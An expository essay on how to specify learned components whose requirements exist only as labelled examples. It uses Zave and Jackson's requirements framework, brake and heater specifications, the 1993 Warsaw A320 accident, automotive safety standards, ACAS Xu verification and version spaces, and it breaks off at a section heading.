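# Specifying a learned component when its requirements are given only by examples

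## Requirements and specifications, shown on a switch and a brake

A specification describes what a part of a machine must do in terms of its inputs and outputs. Engineers normally write one before they build the part, then check the finished part against it. Car brakes, thermostats and airliner landing-gear controls are all made this way. Many machines now also contain parts that nobody wrote a specification for. Their makers collected recordings, labeled each with the answer they wanted, and used a training procedure to adjust a computer program until its answers matched the labels. A manufacturer can build a detector for dangerous heat or impending collisions this way without ever defining "dangerous" or "impending" in words. Anyone who then has to decide whether the detector is correct has no written specification to check it against.

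Cases where the usual method works show how much is missing when requirements are given only by examples. A lamp switch, a car's brakes and a heater's cut-off are simple enough to specify more or less in full. The landing logic of the Airbus A320 was nearly as simple, and it played a part in a fatal accident in 1993.

### Requirement, specification, domain assumption

Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" to mean the same thing. Software engineering researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished the two in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better.

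A requirement is a statement of what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. A specification is a statement, in terms of a component's own inputs and outputs, of what the component must do, and anyone can judge the component right or wrong against it. Between the two lies the domain assumption, a claim about the world that has to hold if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. In University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a summary of the 1997 paper for students, the difference is partly one of grammar: requirements and specifications express wishes, while domain assumptions state what is the case with or without the machine. A short formula ties them together:

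D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "entails". If the domain assumptions D are true and the machine meets the specification S, the requirement R follows. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Berry explains that engineers write D and R in the vocabulary of the environment, such as roads, drivers and food that spoils. For S they may use only the vocabulary of the interface, meaning things that the machine and the environment share, such as a voltage from a sensor. A mathematician can check the step from D and S to R, but Berry points out that the truth of the whole formula is empirical, because D and R concern the real world and someone has to check them by observation.

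Axel van Lamsweerde applies the formula to an automatic handbrake in *From Worlds to Machines*. The requirement is that the handbrake comes off when the engine speeds up. The specification is that the controller must set its brake variable to "off" when its engine variable is "up". The two domain assumptions are that the engine variable is "up" exactly when the engine is speeding up, and that the handbrake comes off exactly when the brake variable is "off". Replacing the variables in the specification with the physical events they stand for gives the requirement, which completes the proof.

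The proof is sound, but the car is still dangerous. People want the brake to release when the driver wants to start, and engine speed is only a stand-in for that wish. Starting the air conditioner also raises the engine's speed, so on a hot day a parked car could release its own handbrake when nobody intends to drive. Van Lamsweerde gives two repairs. The designers can add an exception for the air conditioner, or they can drop engine speed altogether and give the driver a button. They must work around the air conditioner's effect on engine speed because, as he points out, people can weaken or replace a wish but not a fact about the world.

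Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks the specification against what people need. A tester who verifies the handbrake controller feeds it "up", sees "off", and passes it. No amount of such testing would reveal the problem with the air conditioner. Someone has to anticipate it or discover it while using the car in hot weather.

### A lamp with two switches

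A lamp over a staircase has one switch at the bottom and another at the top. The requirement is that a person at either end can turn the light on or off with the switch at hand. This table is a complete specification of the switching circuit:

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Current to the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| up | down | on |
| down | up | on |
| up | up | off |

Two switches with two positions each make four cases, so an electrician can try them all and finish verification in a minute. Showing that the table meets the requirement is just as quick. There are eight possible moves, two from each row, and each leads to a row with the opposite entry in the last column.

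The requirement alone does not determine this table. Each of the four rows could hold "on" or "off", so there are sixteen ways to fill the last column, and two of them let a person at either end change the light. One is the table above. The other has the lamp lit when the switches agree and dark when they differ. People on the stairs would not mind which they got, but the electrician has to pick one, and the specification records the choice.

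Even this circuit relies on domain assumptions: the mains supply is live, the bulb works, and the wiring matches the drawing. If the bulb burns out, the stairs are dark even though the circuit still meets its specification. The circuit is a component that only has to satisfy the four rows of its truth table, while the requirement applies to the whole system, which includes the bulb, the supply and the people who climb the stairs.

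A row of such a table has the same form as a labelled example, which is an input paired with the output that someone wants for it. Developers who train a detector collect positive examples, recorded inputs on which it should react, and negative examples, on which it should not. They run these examples through a program with a large number of adjustable numerical settings. A training algorithm measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers usually hold back some examples to test the result. The result is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour is set by training on data instead of by written instructions. If it goes straight from raw sensor data to a decision or an action, with no intermediate quantity that its designers defined, it is an end-to-end component.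 For the staircase lamp, four examples would cover every possible input, so the examples would be the specification. A camera can deliver more different pictures than anyone could list, so the examples for a detector that uses one can cover only some of its possible inputs.

### A car that has to stop

Brakes already have too many possible inputs to list in a table, because speed, load, pedal force and temperature all vary continuously. Regulators therefore use a few numbers instead. The US rule, *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (eCFR), covers the service brake, which the driver works by foot, and the parking brake. According to the test procedure from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the rule requires a car to make a series of stops within set distances, speeds, pedal forces or decelerations. The counterpart in Europe and elsewhere is *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), from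 UNECE, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules.

The figure that engineers commonly quote for the basic test is a stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, on a dry road with cool brakes. Such a figure is an acceptance criterion, a measurable threshold that a product must reach before anyone may use it. The usual formula behind it has two terms. With the speed v in km/h, the distance in metres may be at most

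0.1v + 0.006v²

which at 100 km/h comes to 10 metres plus 60.

The first term allows for the brakes' response time. A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second, so it covers 10 metres in 0.36 seconds. In that time, pressure has to build up in the brake lines and press the pads against the discs. (The car already slows a little during this time, but the split treats it as still moving at full speed.) The second term is the distance covered while braking. A body that slows from speed u at a constant rate a travels u²/2a before it stops, so to stop within 60 metres the car has to slow at 6.43 metres per second squared, about two thirds of the acceleration of a falling stone.

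These figures determine the requirements for each part. Slowing a 1,500 kg car at 6.43 m/s² takes a force of about 9,600 newtons from the road on the tyres. With wheels of 0.3 m radius, the brakes must supply a total torque of some 2,900 newton-metres. If the front brakes supply 70 per cent of that, each must supply about 1,000. The stop turns roughly 580 kilojoules of kinetic energy into heat, which the discs must absorb without losing their grip. The 0.36 seconds becomes a requirement for the hydraulic lines. A supplier can build a disc to such figures without seeing the car, and can prove on a test bench that it meets them.

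The shares also trade off against each other at a known rate, so two departments can agree on an adjustment using simple arithmetic. If the hydraulics take a tenth of a second longer, the car rolls another 2.8 metres and must then slow at 6.74 m/s² or more to stop within the remaining 57.2 metres.

All this rests on a domain assumption about tyres and road. Slowing at 6.43 m/s² requires a coefficient of friction of at least 0.66, which a good dry surface provides and ice does not. The 70-metre stopping distance therefore holds within stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a product is meant to work. The calculation also excludes the driver's reaction time, because the distance is measured from the moment the foot pushes the pedal. A driver who needs a second to react adds nearly 28 metres. People ultimately want cars not to run into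 things. The braking rule contributes to that, and automatic emergency braking systems take over part of the driver's contribution.

A requirement can stay the same while the specification changes. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, reports a recent proposal to amend the American standard for automated vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The required stopping distances stay exactly the same, but the command that starts the braking, the instruments and the approval papers all need new engineering. The parts that used to sit behind the pedal need a new specification because there is no longer a pedal press to activate them.

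### A heater that has to switch off in time

For many devices, "stop the current when the thermometer on the heated object reaches the limit" is the wrong specification for a heat cut-off, even though a cut-off looks simpler than a brake. *Safe Temperature Regulation*, by Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues, explains why with a model of two bodies, a heat source and the object it warms, whose temperature must stay between a minimum and a maximum.

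Heat flows from the source to the object in proportion to the difference between their temperatures, and leaks from the object to the surroundings in the same fashion. When the current stops, the source is still hotter than the object and goes on warming it. The object's temperature peaks only when inflow and outflow balance. Write H for the temperature of the source, T for that of the object and A for that of the surroundings, with g and k as the two rates of heat transfer. The balance is then

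g(H − T) = k(T − A), so T = (gH + kA) / (g + k)

With the current off, the source can only cool, so the object never climbs past this value. The controller, however, gets to decide only every so often, and between two decisions the source may warm by some amount w, which follows from its electrical power and its capacity to hold heat. If M is the highest temperature that the object may reach, the controller may heat only while

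H ≤ (M(g + k) − kA) / g − w

Suppose the two rates are equal, the room is at 20°C and the limit is 40°C. The fraction is then 60°C. If the source can gain two degrees between decisions, the controller has to stop heating once the source passes 58°C. This specification doesn't mention the object's temperature, even though that is the only temperature that matters and the one the requirement limits. A short physical derivation connects the specification to the requirement.

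Isasa and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their controller keeps the object within its temperature range for an unlimited time. The theorem follows the pattern of Zave and Jackson's formula, with the equations of heat flow and some starting conditions as D, the controller's two rules as S, and the temperature range as R. Working out the proof revealed the assumptions it needed. The surroundings must keep a constant temperature and be no warmer than the object, the controller must run on time, and the source must begin to warm as soon as the current flows. The researchers also had no safe action to fall back on, because switching off when in doubt can do harm if the object must not get too cold, as with an organ awaiting transplant. They then ran the controller on a physical apparatus and found that it coped with errors in calibration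 and in the estimated temperatures, which a proof could not have shown.

Commercial products come with thinner documents. Larsen, Mikucionis and colleagues, in *Testing Real-Time Embedded Software using UPPAAL-TRON*, tested a refrigeration controller that the Danish company Danfoss sold in large numbers for cold rooms and supermarket refrigerators. Its central rule starts the compressor when the room air warms to a set point plus a fixed margin, and stops it when the air returns to the set point. An alarm sounds if the temperature stays above an alarm limit for longer than a set delay. The controller smooths the sensor readings by adding four fifths of the old average to one fifth of the new reading, so a sudden rise of ten degrees first appears as a rise of two. This is sensible for a cold room, where air warms slowly, and it builds in an assumption about how fast the air can warm.

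The researchers could not turn the company's requirements document and user manual into an exact model because neither text gave any tolerance for timing. It was unclear, for example, whether it was a fault if the compressor started a second and a half after the temperature crossed the threshold. So they guessed a tolerance and tested the controller. When it failed, they loosened the tolerance, and when it passed, they tightened the tolerance until it failed. They then asked the Danfoss engineers whether the behaviour they had found was acceptable. Their model allows two seconds for the compressor relay. Although the documents were incomplete, everyone could see that the missing information was a number of seconds, and whom to ask for it.

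They also kept their assumptions about the room separate from their model of the controller, which helps when testing, for example, a cooling controller with one step of its logic missing. If testers let the simulated temperature change arbitrarily, they can catch the fault. If they simulate only rooms in which the cooling unit works as it should, the sequence of temperatures that exposes the fault never occurs. Larsen and colleagues add that a fault the real surroundings can never provoke may not matter, so whether it counts as a fault depends on D.

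### Why the wish becomes a text

The specifications in these cases rely heavily on metres, seconds, degrees and newtons. Each term can be measured with an instrument, so two testers who disagree about a stopping distance can measure again. Zave and Jackson call the plain-language account of what a formal term refers to in the world its designation. The designation for "temperature of the air in the room" takes one sentence, plus perhaps a note on where to hang the sensor.

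The specifications also define a response to every input. This is easy for the lamp, but a thermostat can be exposed to infinitely many temperatures. A single threshold covers them all, including those nobody had in mind when writing the rule, because every temperature falls on one side or the other. The designers of the handbrake overlooked a case, but their controller still had a definite instruction for it, and a reader could have worked out from the text what the car would do.

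Engineers can also divide a requirement among parts. They can split seventy metres into ten and sixty because distances add up, and use the equations of mechanics to turn the sixty into a force and a torque. Van Lamsweerde describes the general pattern as a tree of arguments, in which specifications and assumptions at the bottom entail a requirement, which together with further assumptions entails a larger one, and so on up to what people originally wanted. When an assumption turns out to be false, the engineers can follow the tree to the specifications that depended on it.

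Testing is practical only because physics connects the cases. Under the formula above, a car may take up to 20 metres to stop from 50 km/h and up to 70 metres from 100 km/h. If it meets both limits, engineers do not expect it to need 200 metres from 75 km/h, because the same pads press on the same discs with the same force and only the speed differs. Engineers also use the theory to predict where this regularity is likely to fail, such as when brakes get hot or wheels lock, and they add tests there. Even so, NHTSA warns manufacturers that passing the tests in its own laboratory procedure does not necessarily mean a vehicle complies. Engineers infer how the car will perform in all other stops from those on the test track, and the physics they rely on is another domain assumption, though an unusually well-tested one.

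### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) contains second-by-second data from the flight recorders.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, thrust reversers that redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Reversers that open in flight can cause a crash, so the designers needed a condition for being on the ground that sensors could measure. The specification they chose is hardly longer than the thermostat's. The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers of both main landing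 gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers would extend on the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

Other crews had reported windshear, sudden changes of wind close to the ground. The pilots therefore came in about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed, and they also had a strong tailwind. They leaned the aircraft to the right against the crosswind. The right wheels touched 770 metres down the runway, and the crew believed they had landed. They tried the wheel brakes without effect and pulled the reverser levers to full. At that speed, the wings were still carrying much of the weight. Nine seconds passed before the left shock absorber was compressed, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers then activated, and the wheel brakes took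 hold about four seconds later. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the crew could use these devices when the aircraft was on the runway and not before. The specification for the reversers was to unlock them when both shock absorbers were compressed. Meeting this specification would satisfy the requirement only if both shock absorbers were compressed exactly when the aircraft was on the runway. That assumption was false for the nine seconds in which the aircraft ran along the runway on one side of its landing gear. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and its account gives no sign that the logic failed to follow its specified conditions, so the logic would have passed a test against its specification.

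Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have made a different assumption, that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. But tyres that ride up on a film of water need not turn, and the commission thought that this aquaplaning had probably begun at the start of the landing roll. That could explain why the alternative condition for the spoilers did not help. The reversers did not depend on wheel speed, so in their case the assumption about the shock absorbers must be at fault.

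How much blame the design deserves is a separate question. The commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have gone around after touchdown. The commission estimated that the high ground speed lengthened the landing roll by about 40 per cent. It listed design features that limited the use of the brakes second, alongside gaps in the operations manual. The University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* mentions a later causal analysis that identified basic factors the commission's report describes but does not list as causes. The distances suggest that the delay mattered. The aircraft travelled 755 metres between first touching the runway and compressing its left shock absorber, and by the commission's figures it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. Allowing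 the brakes to work earlier still might not have saved it, because wheels with little weight on them brake badly. Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, insists in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that nobody can judge whether such effects are important without numbers, especially where software is involved.

The documents also had faults. According to the commission's narrative, the wheel brakes do not work until the wheels reach a speed of 72 knots. Its description of the braking system does not include that condition, and there the brakes work once the wheels exceed 0.8 of a reference speed calculated by a computer. At least one of these accounts must be wrong. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, rewrote the crew manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation and found ambiguities and omissions. Readers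 can find such faults because they can compare the sentences with one another.

A product can therefore meet a short, measurable specification, and people can still die because the underlying requirement was not met. After the Warsaw accident, however, the investigators could identify where the specification failed. Its clause about two shock absorbers did not match the aircraft's actual situation for nine seconds of the recorder data. The crew had no way to override the lock, and the commission addressed this clause by recommending that Airbus study an emergency use of spoilers and reversers that would not depend on the aircraft's own conditions for being on the ground.

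## Why dangerous heat and impending collision have no ready definition

The A320's designers had written down the clause that failed, so investigators could identify it after the Warsaw accident. The makers of two other machines have no such clause. One machine is a camera above a kitchen stove, with a program that sounds an alarm when the picture shows dangerous heat. The other is a car component that applies the brakes when a collision is about to happen. In both cases, the makers trained a neural network on recordings they had collected and labelled.

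Engineers could still try to write the missing sentence, beginning with "sound the alarm if and only if", but three obstacles can stop them. Perhaps nobody knows the conditions that define the concept. The conditions may be clear in the world but impossible to state in terms of the camera's output. Or they may change with the purpose and the surroundings. Engineers need to know which obstacle they face, because a better sensor can measure a temperature that a picture doesn't show, but it can't provide a definition of a pedestrian.

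### Recognising a pedestrian

The braking component has to react to a pedestrian and ignore a drifting plastic bag. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A full definition needs conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does. "A person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair and includes a passenger walking down the aisle of a bus. "An upright figure with two legs" fits a shop-window mannequin but not a child crouching over a ball. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that people need examples as well. A rule such as "less than nine feet tall" can filter out some false alarms, but other objects, such as letterboxes, also meet it.

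In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car did not identify the imminent collision with the bicycle until just before impact, according to Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*. People could argue over whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The car is required not to hit her either way, but a program that sorts objects into classes has to assign her to one.

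People recognise pedestrians reliably without a definition, so they can label recordings and identify a detector's mistakes.

### Reading temperature from a picture

Temperature has a definition and can be measured with a thermometer. The makers of the stove alarm could set a limit for metal that people may touch, say 60°C, and anyone could check whether a pan exceeds it. But an ordinary camera records only red, green and blue values for each pixel. Solid objects don't begin to glow visibly until around 525°C, so a pan at 200°C can look exactly like a cold one. The program has to rely on indirect signs such as steam, smoking oil or the position of a knob. Steam is an unreliable sign because a kettle in normal use also produces it, while a hot, dry pan does not.

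In Zave and Jackson's terms, "hotter than 60°C" describes the environment, while the specification can refer only to pixel values. Someone would have to write a domain assumption that connects the two for every kitchen, pan and lamp.

A thermal camera narrows the gap without closing it. It measures infrared radiation, which a surface partly emits and partly reflects. Write T for the true temperature of the pan in kelvin, S for that of the surroundings, and ε for the fraction of the maximum possible radiation that the surface gives off. If the camera's software treats every surface as a perfect emitter, it reports a temperature R, where, taking all wavelengths together,

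R⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)S⁴

A matt black pan has an ε close to 1, and the reading is about right. A polished steel pan with an ε of 0.1, at 200°C in a 20°C room, gives a reading of roughly 55°C, which is under the limit. The designers can correct for this if they know the material, or they can put a thermometer in the pan. The thermometer would let them use a specification like the ones for heaters and refrigerators, but every pan would need a wire.

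### Contact that does no harm

Even with perfect measurements, the makers would have to define which heat is dangerous, because an alarm that reacted to every hot pan would go off during ordinary cooking. A pot of soup at 100°C is supposed to be that hot on the stove, but it is a hazard at the edge of a table within a toddler's reach.

Roboticists have the same difficulty with collisions. Most motion-planning software looks for a path on which the robot touches nothing except its target, and in a full cupboard there may be no such path. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that permits some contact. In one scene, a robot arm has to reach a spice jar behind a toy bear and a wine glass. The researchers give a picture of the scene to GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, and it rates how bad it would be to touch each object, from 0 to 10. The bear gets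 3 and the glass 8. The planner may push objects rated 5 or less. It also estimates where a pushed object would end up, because whether a push is harmful can depend on which side it comes from.

A list of object types could not replace these scores, because the risk of hitting an object also depends on what is next to it. In *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe* (Bovitz, 2026), Owalekar explains that hitting a plastic bottle next to a glass one is as risky as hitting the glass one, because the plastic bottle will knock into the glass.

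In simulation the planner succeeded in 73.75 per cent of trials. A version with every cost set to zero, which made all contact equally acceptable, succeeded in 65 per cent, and a version that had to avoid all contact succeeded in 15.75 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from permitting contact at all, and judging which contact is acceptable added about nine points. The definition of success also relied on judgement. A trial counted as a success only if the total cost of the objects hit, by GPT-4o's own scores, stayed under 10 and the unsafe objects moved less than 10 cm. A person had picked out the unsafe objects in each scene. Ling and colleagues therefore also asked 25 people to compare videos, and these viewers preferred the planners that used the scores. The researchers still list scores that did not match human preferences among the main causes of failure on the real robot.

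Numbers define part of the boundary between safe and dangerous collisions. As Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues explain in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, under ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, a collision with a person counts as safe if the contact forces stay below certain limits. These limits are based on the onset of pain and depend on the part of the body. But Vorndamme and colleagues note that they mainly concern the impact itself. A robot that stops dead after a gentle touch may leave someone clamped against a table, so stopping, the standard response to a collision, is safe in some situations and harmful in others.

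### The case for distance and closing speed

One could object that a collision is already defined as two bodies touching, and that physics predicts when they will touch. If an obstacle is d metres away and the gap closes at v metres per second, contact follows after d/v seconds. A designer can specify a threshold for that time without using examples.

The objection is stronger than it looks, because a camera can supply the ratio without measuring distance or speed. An object of height H at distance d has an image height of h = fH/d, where f depends on the lens. If the gap closes at speed v, the image grows at a rate of fHv/d². Dividing the height by the growth rate gives d/v, and the object's real size cancels out, so here a condition about the world does translate into a condition about pixels. An outline that is 100 pixels high and grows by 50 pixels per second belongs to something two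 seconds away, whether it is a child or a lorry.

The translation starts from an outline, though, and something has to decide which pixels form one object and whether that object matters. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, but its users face the same question. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD, consider an emergency brake that relies on radar alone. They point out that it may mistake a drink can or a manhole cover for a car. A better sensor might solve that, but they add a harder case. Developers test these brakes with dummy cars designed to look real to the sensor and do no damage when hit. Hitting a dummy is a collision by the definition, but nobody needs protection from it.

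"Impending" is the other weak point, since d/v gives the time to contact only if nobody changes speed or direction. A car entering a bend at 50 km/h may have a parked van 20 metres straight ahead, less than a second and a half away, and drivers routinely pass such vans safely. Requiring the brake to act only when a collision is unavoidable can delay braking until the car no longer has room to stop. Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h, with the same 6.43 m/s² of grip as in the braking test. To stop in time, it has to start braking 60 metres away, about 2.2 seconds before contact at that speed. To steer around the obstacle, it has to move perhaps two metres sideways, which takes √(2 × 2 / 6.43), or 0.79 seconds. The driver can therefore still avoid the obstacle by steering until it is about 22 metres away. If the brake acts only from that point, the car hits the obstacle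 at about 80 km/h.

Spanfelner and colleagues reach the same conclusion without these figures. They write that a system using physical constraints alone could know that a collision is unavoidable only several hundred milliseconds ahead. For a useful warning, its designers must add assumptions about drivers' reaction times, the condition of the tyres and what other vehicles will do. Any such assumption will sometimes be false, and the car will then brake unnecessarily, perhaps with a lorry close behind. The number of needless stops worth accepting to prevent one crash depends on the system's purpose and cannot be determined from distance and speed.

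So the objection holds for part of the problem. Designers can define contact, measure distance and set a threshold, but a complete rule for when to brake also requires them to decide which objects count and which possible outcomes to guard against.

### What the car-safety standards take for granted

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It arranges development in a V shape. On the way down, engineers identify hazards, set safety goals and refine these into requirements for the system, the software and each software unit. On the way up, they test each level against its written requirements. The current edition dates from 2018 and explicitly calls for a specification of software safety requirements, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

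This works only if every level has a complete written specification. Spanfelner and colleagues observed that object recognition does not meet this condition. Anti-lock brakes rest on physical models that are complete enough to yield full technical specifications. For a video system, developers instead have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of classified driving footage, and no specification covers images outside that collection. Unit tests can then confirm that each artificial neuron computes its output correctly, but this does not show whether the car brakes for the right things.

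They contrast this with an airbag whose makers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration in a certain direction. A pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag opened, and the case went to Germany's Federal Court. Like the specification for the A320's reversers, this one was complete but wrong. Engineers can examine such a rule and estimate where it will fail before anyone builds the product, which they cannot do for a detector whose rule forms only during training.

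Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed how many of the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 still work without a specification or without a program that people can interpret. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer work, even if people can read the program. With a specification but a program nobody can interpret, 97 per cent of the testing methods still work, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. A neural network for recognising pedestrians usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable program.

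Later standards acknowledge the problem. ISO 21448 covers cars that cause harm without malfunctioning, and instructs engineers to look for triggering events such as bad weather. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that an early version listed aspects to consider when testing perception but did not specify the tests. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for manufacturers to provide at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but does not prescribe the tests either.

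ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both ISO standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It defines an AI model as something that draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge", so development no longer starts from a complete specification. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which developers are to derive the AI system's safety requirements, including its intended functions, the safety requirements that engineers have allocated to it from a higher level of the design, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation.

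The hard step is allocating the vehicle's requirements to the learned component. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, report that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the requirements for the whole vehicle are finished and gives no specific method for connecting them to the learned component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that nobody has yet broken down the acceptable risk for a car that drives itself under limited conditions into error rates for its parts.

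Nolte and colleagues show how a safety goal could be connected to a requirement on training data. In their example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. They find that the description of the car's surroundings omitted hidden areas that might contain people, and from this they derive a requirement that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas. This requirement is clear and checkable, but it doesn't specify what the component must output for a given picture.

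They also argue that engineers blame machine learning for too much. Forgetting about hidden pedestrians would have been just as dangerous in a hand-written program, because the problem comes from the variety of the streets. The correction is fair, and it also applies to the definition of a pedestrian. A programmer would lack that definition too, but learning lets developers build the detector without it.

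### Where a requirement can attach

The braking system's internal design also matters. Engineers have traditionally built automated driving systems from modules whose outputs they defined. An end-to-end network converts camera images directly into brake commands. The table compares the two kinds of system during a stop from 100 km/h.

| Stage | Output in a modular system | A requirement that fits there | End-to-end system |
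|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera, radar and laser readings | Cover a stated field of view | The same readings |
| Perception | List of objects with class, position and speed | Report a stationary car 60 m ahead to within 1 m | No defined output |
| Prediction | Likely path of each object | Allow for the car in front braking at full force | No defined output |
| Decision | Brake or do not brake | Brake when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance | Brake or do not brake |
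| Braking | Force at the wheels | Slow the car at 6.43 m/s² | The same |

The list of objects lets engineers calculate how good perception must be. If a car is 57 metres away but the system reports 60, braking starts three metres too late, and the impact speed is √(2 × 6.43 × 3), or 6.2 m/s, about 22 km/h. The brake and camera teams can negotiate how many metres each is allowed, as the brake designers did with tenths of a second. Testers can also compare the list with the true positions. Hoss and colleagues cite American guidance that checking these outputs makes it much easier to assess how a car detects and responds to objects than watching only its path, because testers learn at what range it detects an obstacle and whether it has the size and class right.

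The end-to-end system reports no distance that could be three metres off. If the car brakes late, the network may have misestimated the distance, misclassified the obstacle as a shadow, or reproduced the habits of late-braking drivers in its training recordings, and the output is the same in each case. Salay and colleagues conclude that a network that steered directly from raw sensor data had no software units in the standard's sense. Researchers may find groups of neurons that seem to track lanes or distances, but this structure is a by-product of training and can change arbitrarily when the network is retrained on slightly different data. Developers can also train the network to report a distance alongside its command, but nothing guarantees that the command depends on the reported distance. In 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

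Dividing the system into modules confines the problem of defining a pedestrian to the perception stage but does not solve it. That stage is normally a learned component itself, and its developers still have only examples of what counts as a pedestrian. Every later stage can have a written specification. The makers of the stove alarm can similarly choose between training a network to go from video to alarm and having one stage estimate temperatures while another applies a rule about who is within reach.

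### Networks with a table behind them

A learned component can still have a specification. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its developers calculated a very large table of scores for each possible advisory in each kind of encounter. The table needed more memory than the onboard equipment had, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The networks take the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and output scores for five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

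MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* treats these networks much like any other engineered part. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer safely apart in height. Ten written properties become 186 requirements, because each property counts once for every network it applies to. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the least likely advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. One network violates this property. In the counterexample the software produces, the other aircraft is 55,950 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at 41 feet per second against the drone's 1,185, yet the network ranks "clear of conflict" last of the five possible advisories.

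The property shows that the network was wrong without anyone having to label this case, and engineers could also look up the corresponding entry in the table. According to Marko and colleagues, learned controllers typically allow a precise mathematical statement of what they should do, whereas for perception the training data form only an implicit specification, a status that others dispute. ACAS Xu counts as control because other equipment has already found the aircraft and measured its distance, angle and speed. The table may still rest on false assumptions about how pilots fly, and checking it against real encounters is validation, as it was for the A320. However, its developers can generate a correct label for any encounter, including ones that no aircraft has ever flown into, while the makers of the stove alarm have only the recordings they collected.

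## What a finite set of examples determines

How much the labelled recordings determine about the stove alarm's behaviour depends on which rules the makers' training program could have produced. Two labelled readings can be enough to fix a thermostat's limit, but even ten thousand labelled pictures may not restrict the answer for the next picture at all.

The hypothesis class is the set of input-output functions that a learning method can produce. For a neural network, these are all the functions that its adjustable settings can produce. The version space is the set of functions in that class that match every example given so far. Tom Mitchell, the computer scientist who developed the idea, also described a simple learning method that starts with the whole class and removes every function that gets an example wrong. If the remaining functions give different outputs for other inputs, the examples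 underdetermine the rule.

### A threshold in whole degrees

Suppose a thermometer on the pan shows whole degrees from 0 to 300. The alarm may use only rules of the form "react at t degrees and above", with t between 1 and 300, so the class has 300 functions. A reading of 20 labelled "no" removes the 20 rules that react at 20. A reading of 100 labelled "yes" removes the 200 rules with thresholds above 100. Of the 80 rules that remain, some react at 50°C and others don't. But all of them react at 150 and none reacts at 10, so the two examples also determine the output at those unlabelled readings.

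Adding a "no" at 59 and a "yes" at 60 leaves only t = 60, because the "no" excludes every threshold up to 59 and the "yes" excludes every threshold above 60. These two examples would have been enough without the others because they are adjacent. A "no" at 50 and a "yes" at 70 would leave twenty thresholds. If the thermometer showed tenths of a degree, even 59 and 60 would leave ten.

One wrong label can empty the version space. If someone mistakenly marks 61 as "no", no threshold fits all the examples. This makes the method fragile for learning, but it helps people check the examples, because the contradiction shows that either a label is wrong or the rule isn't a threshold.

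### Sixteen pixels

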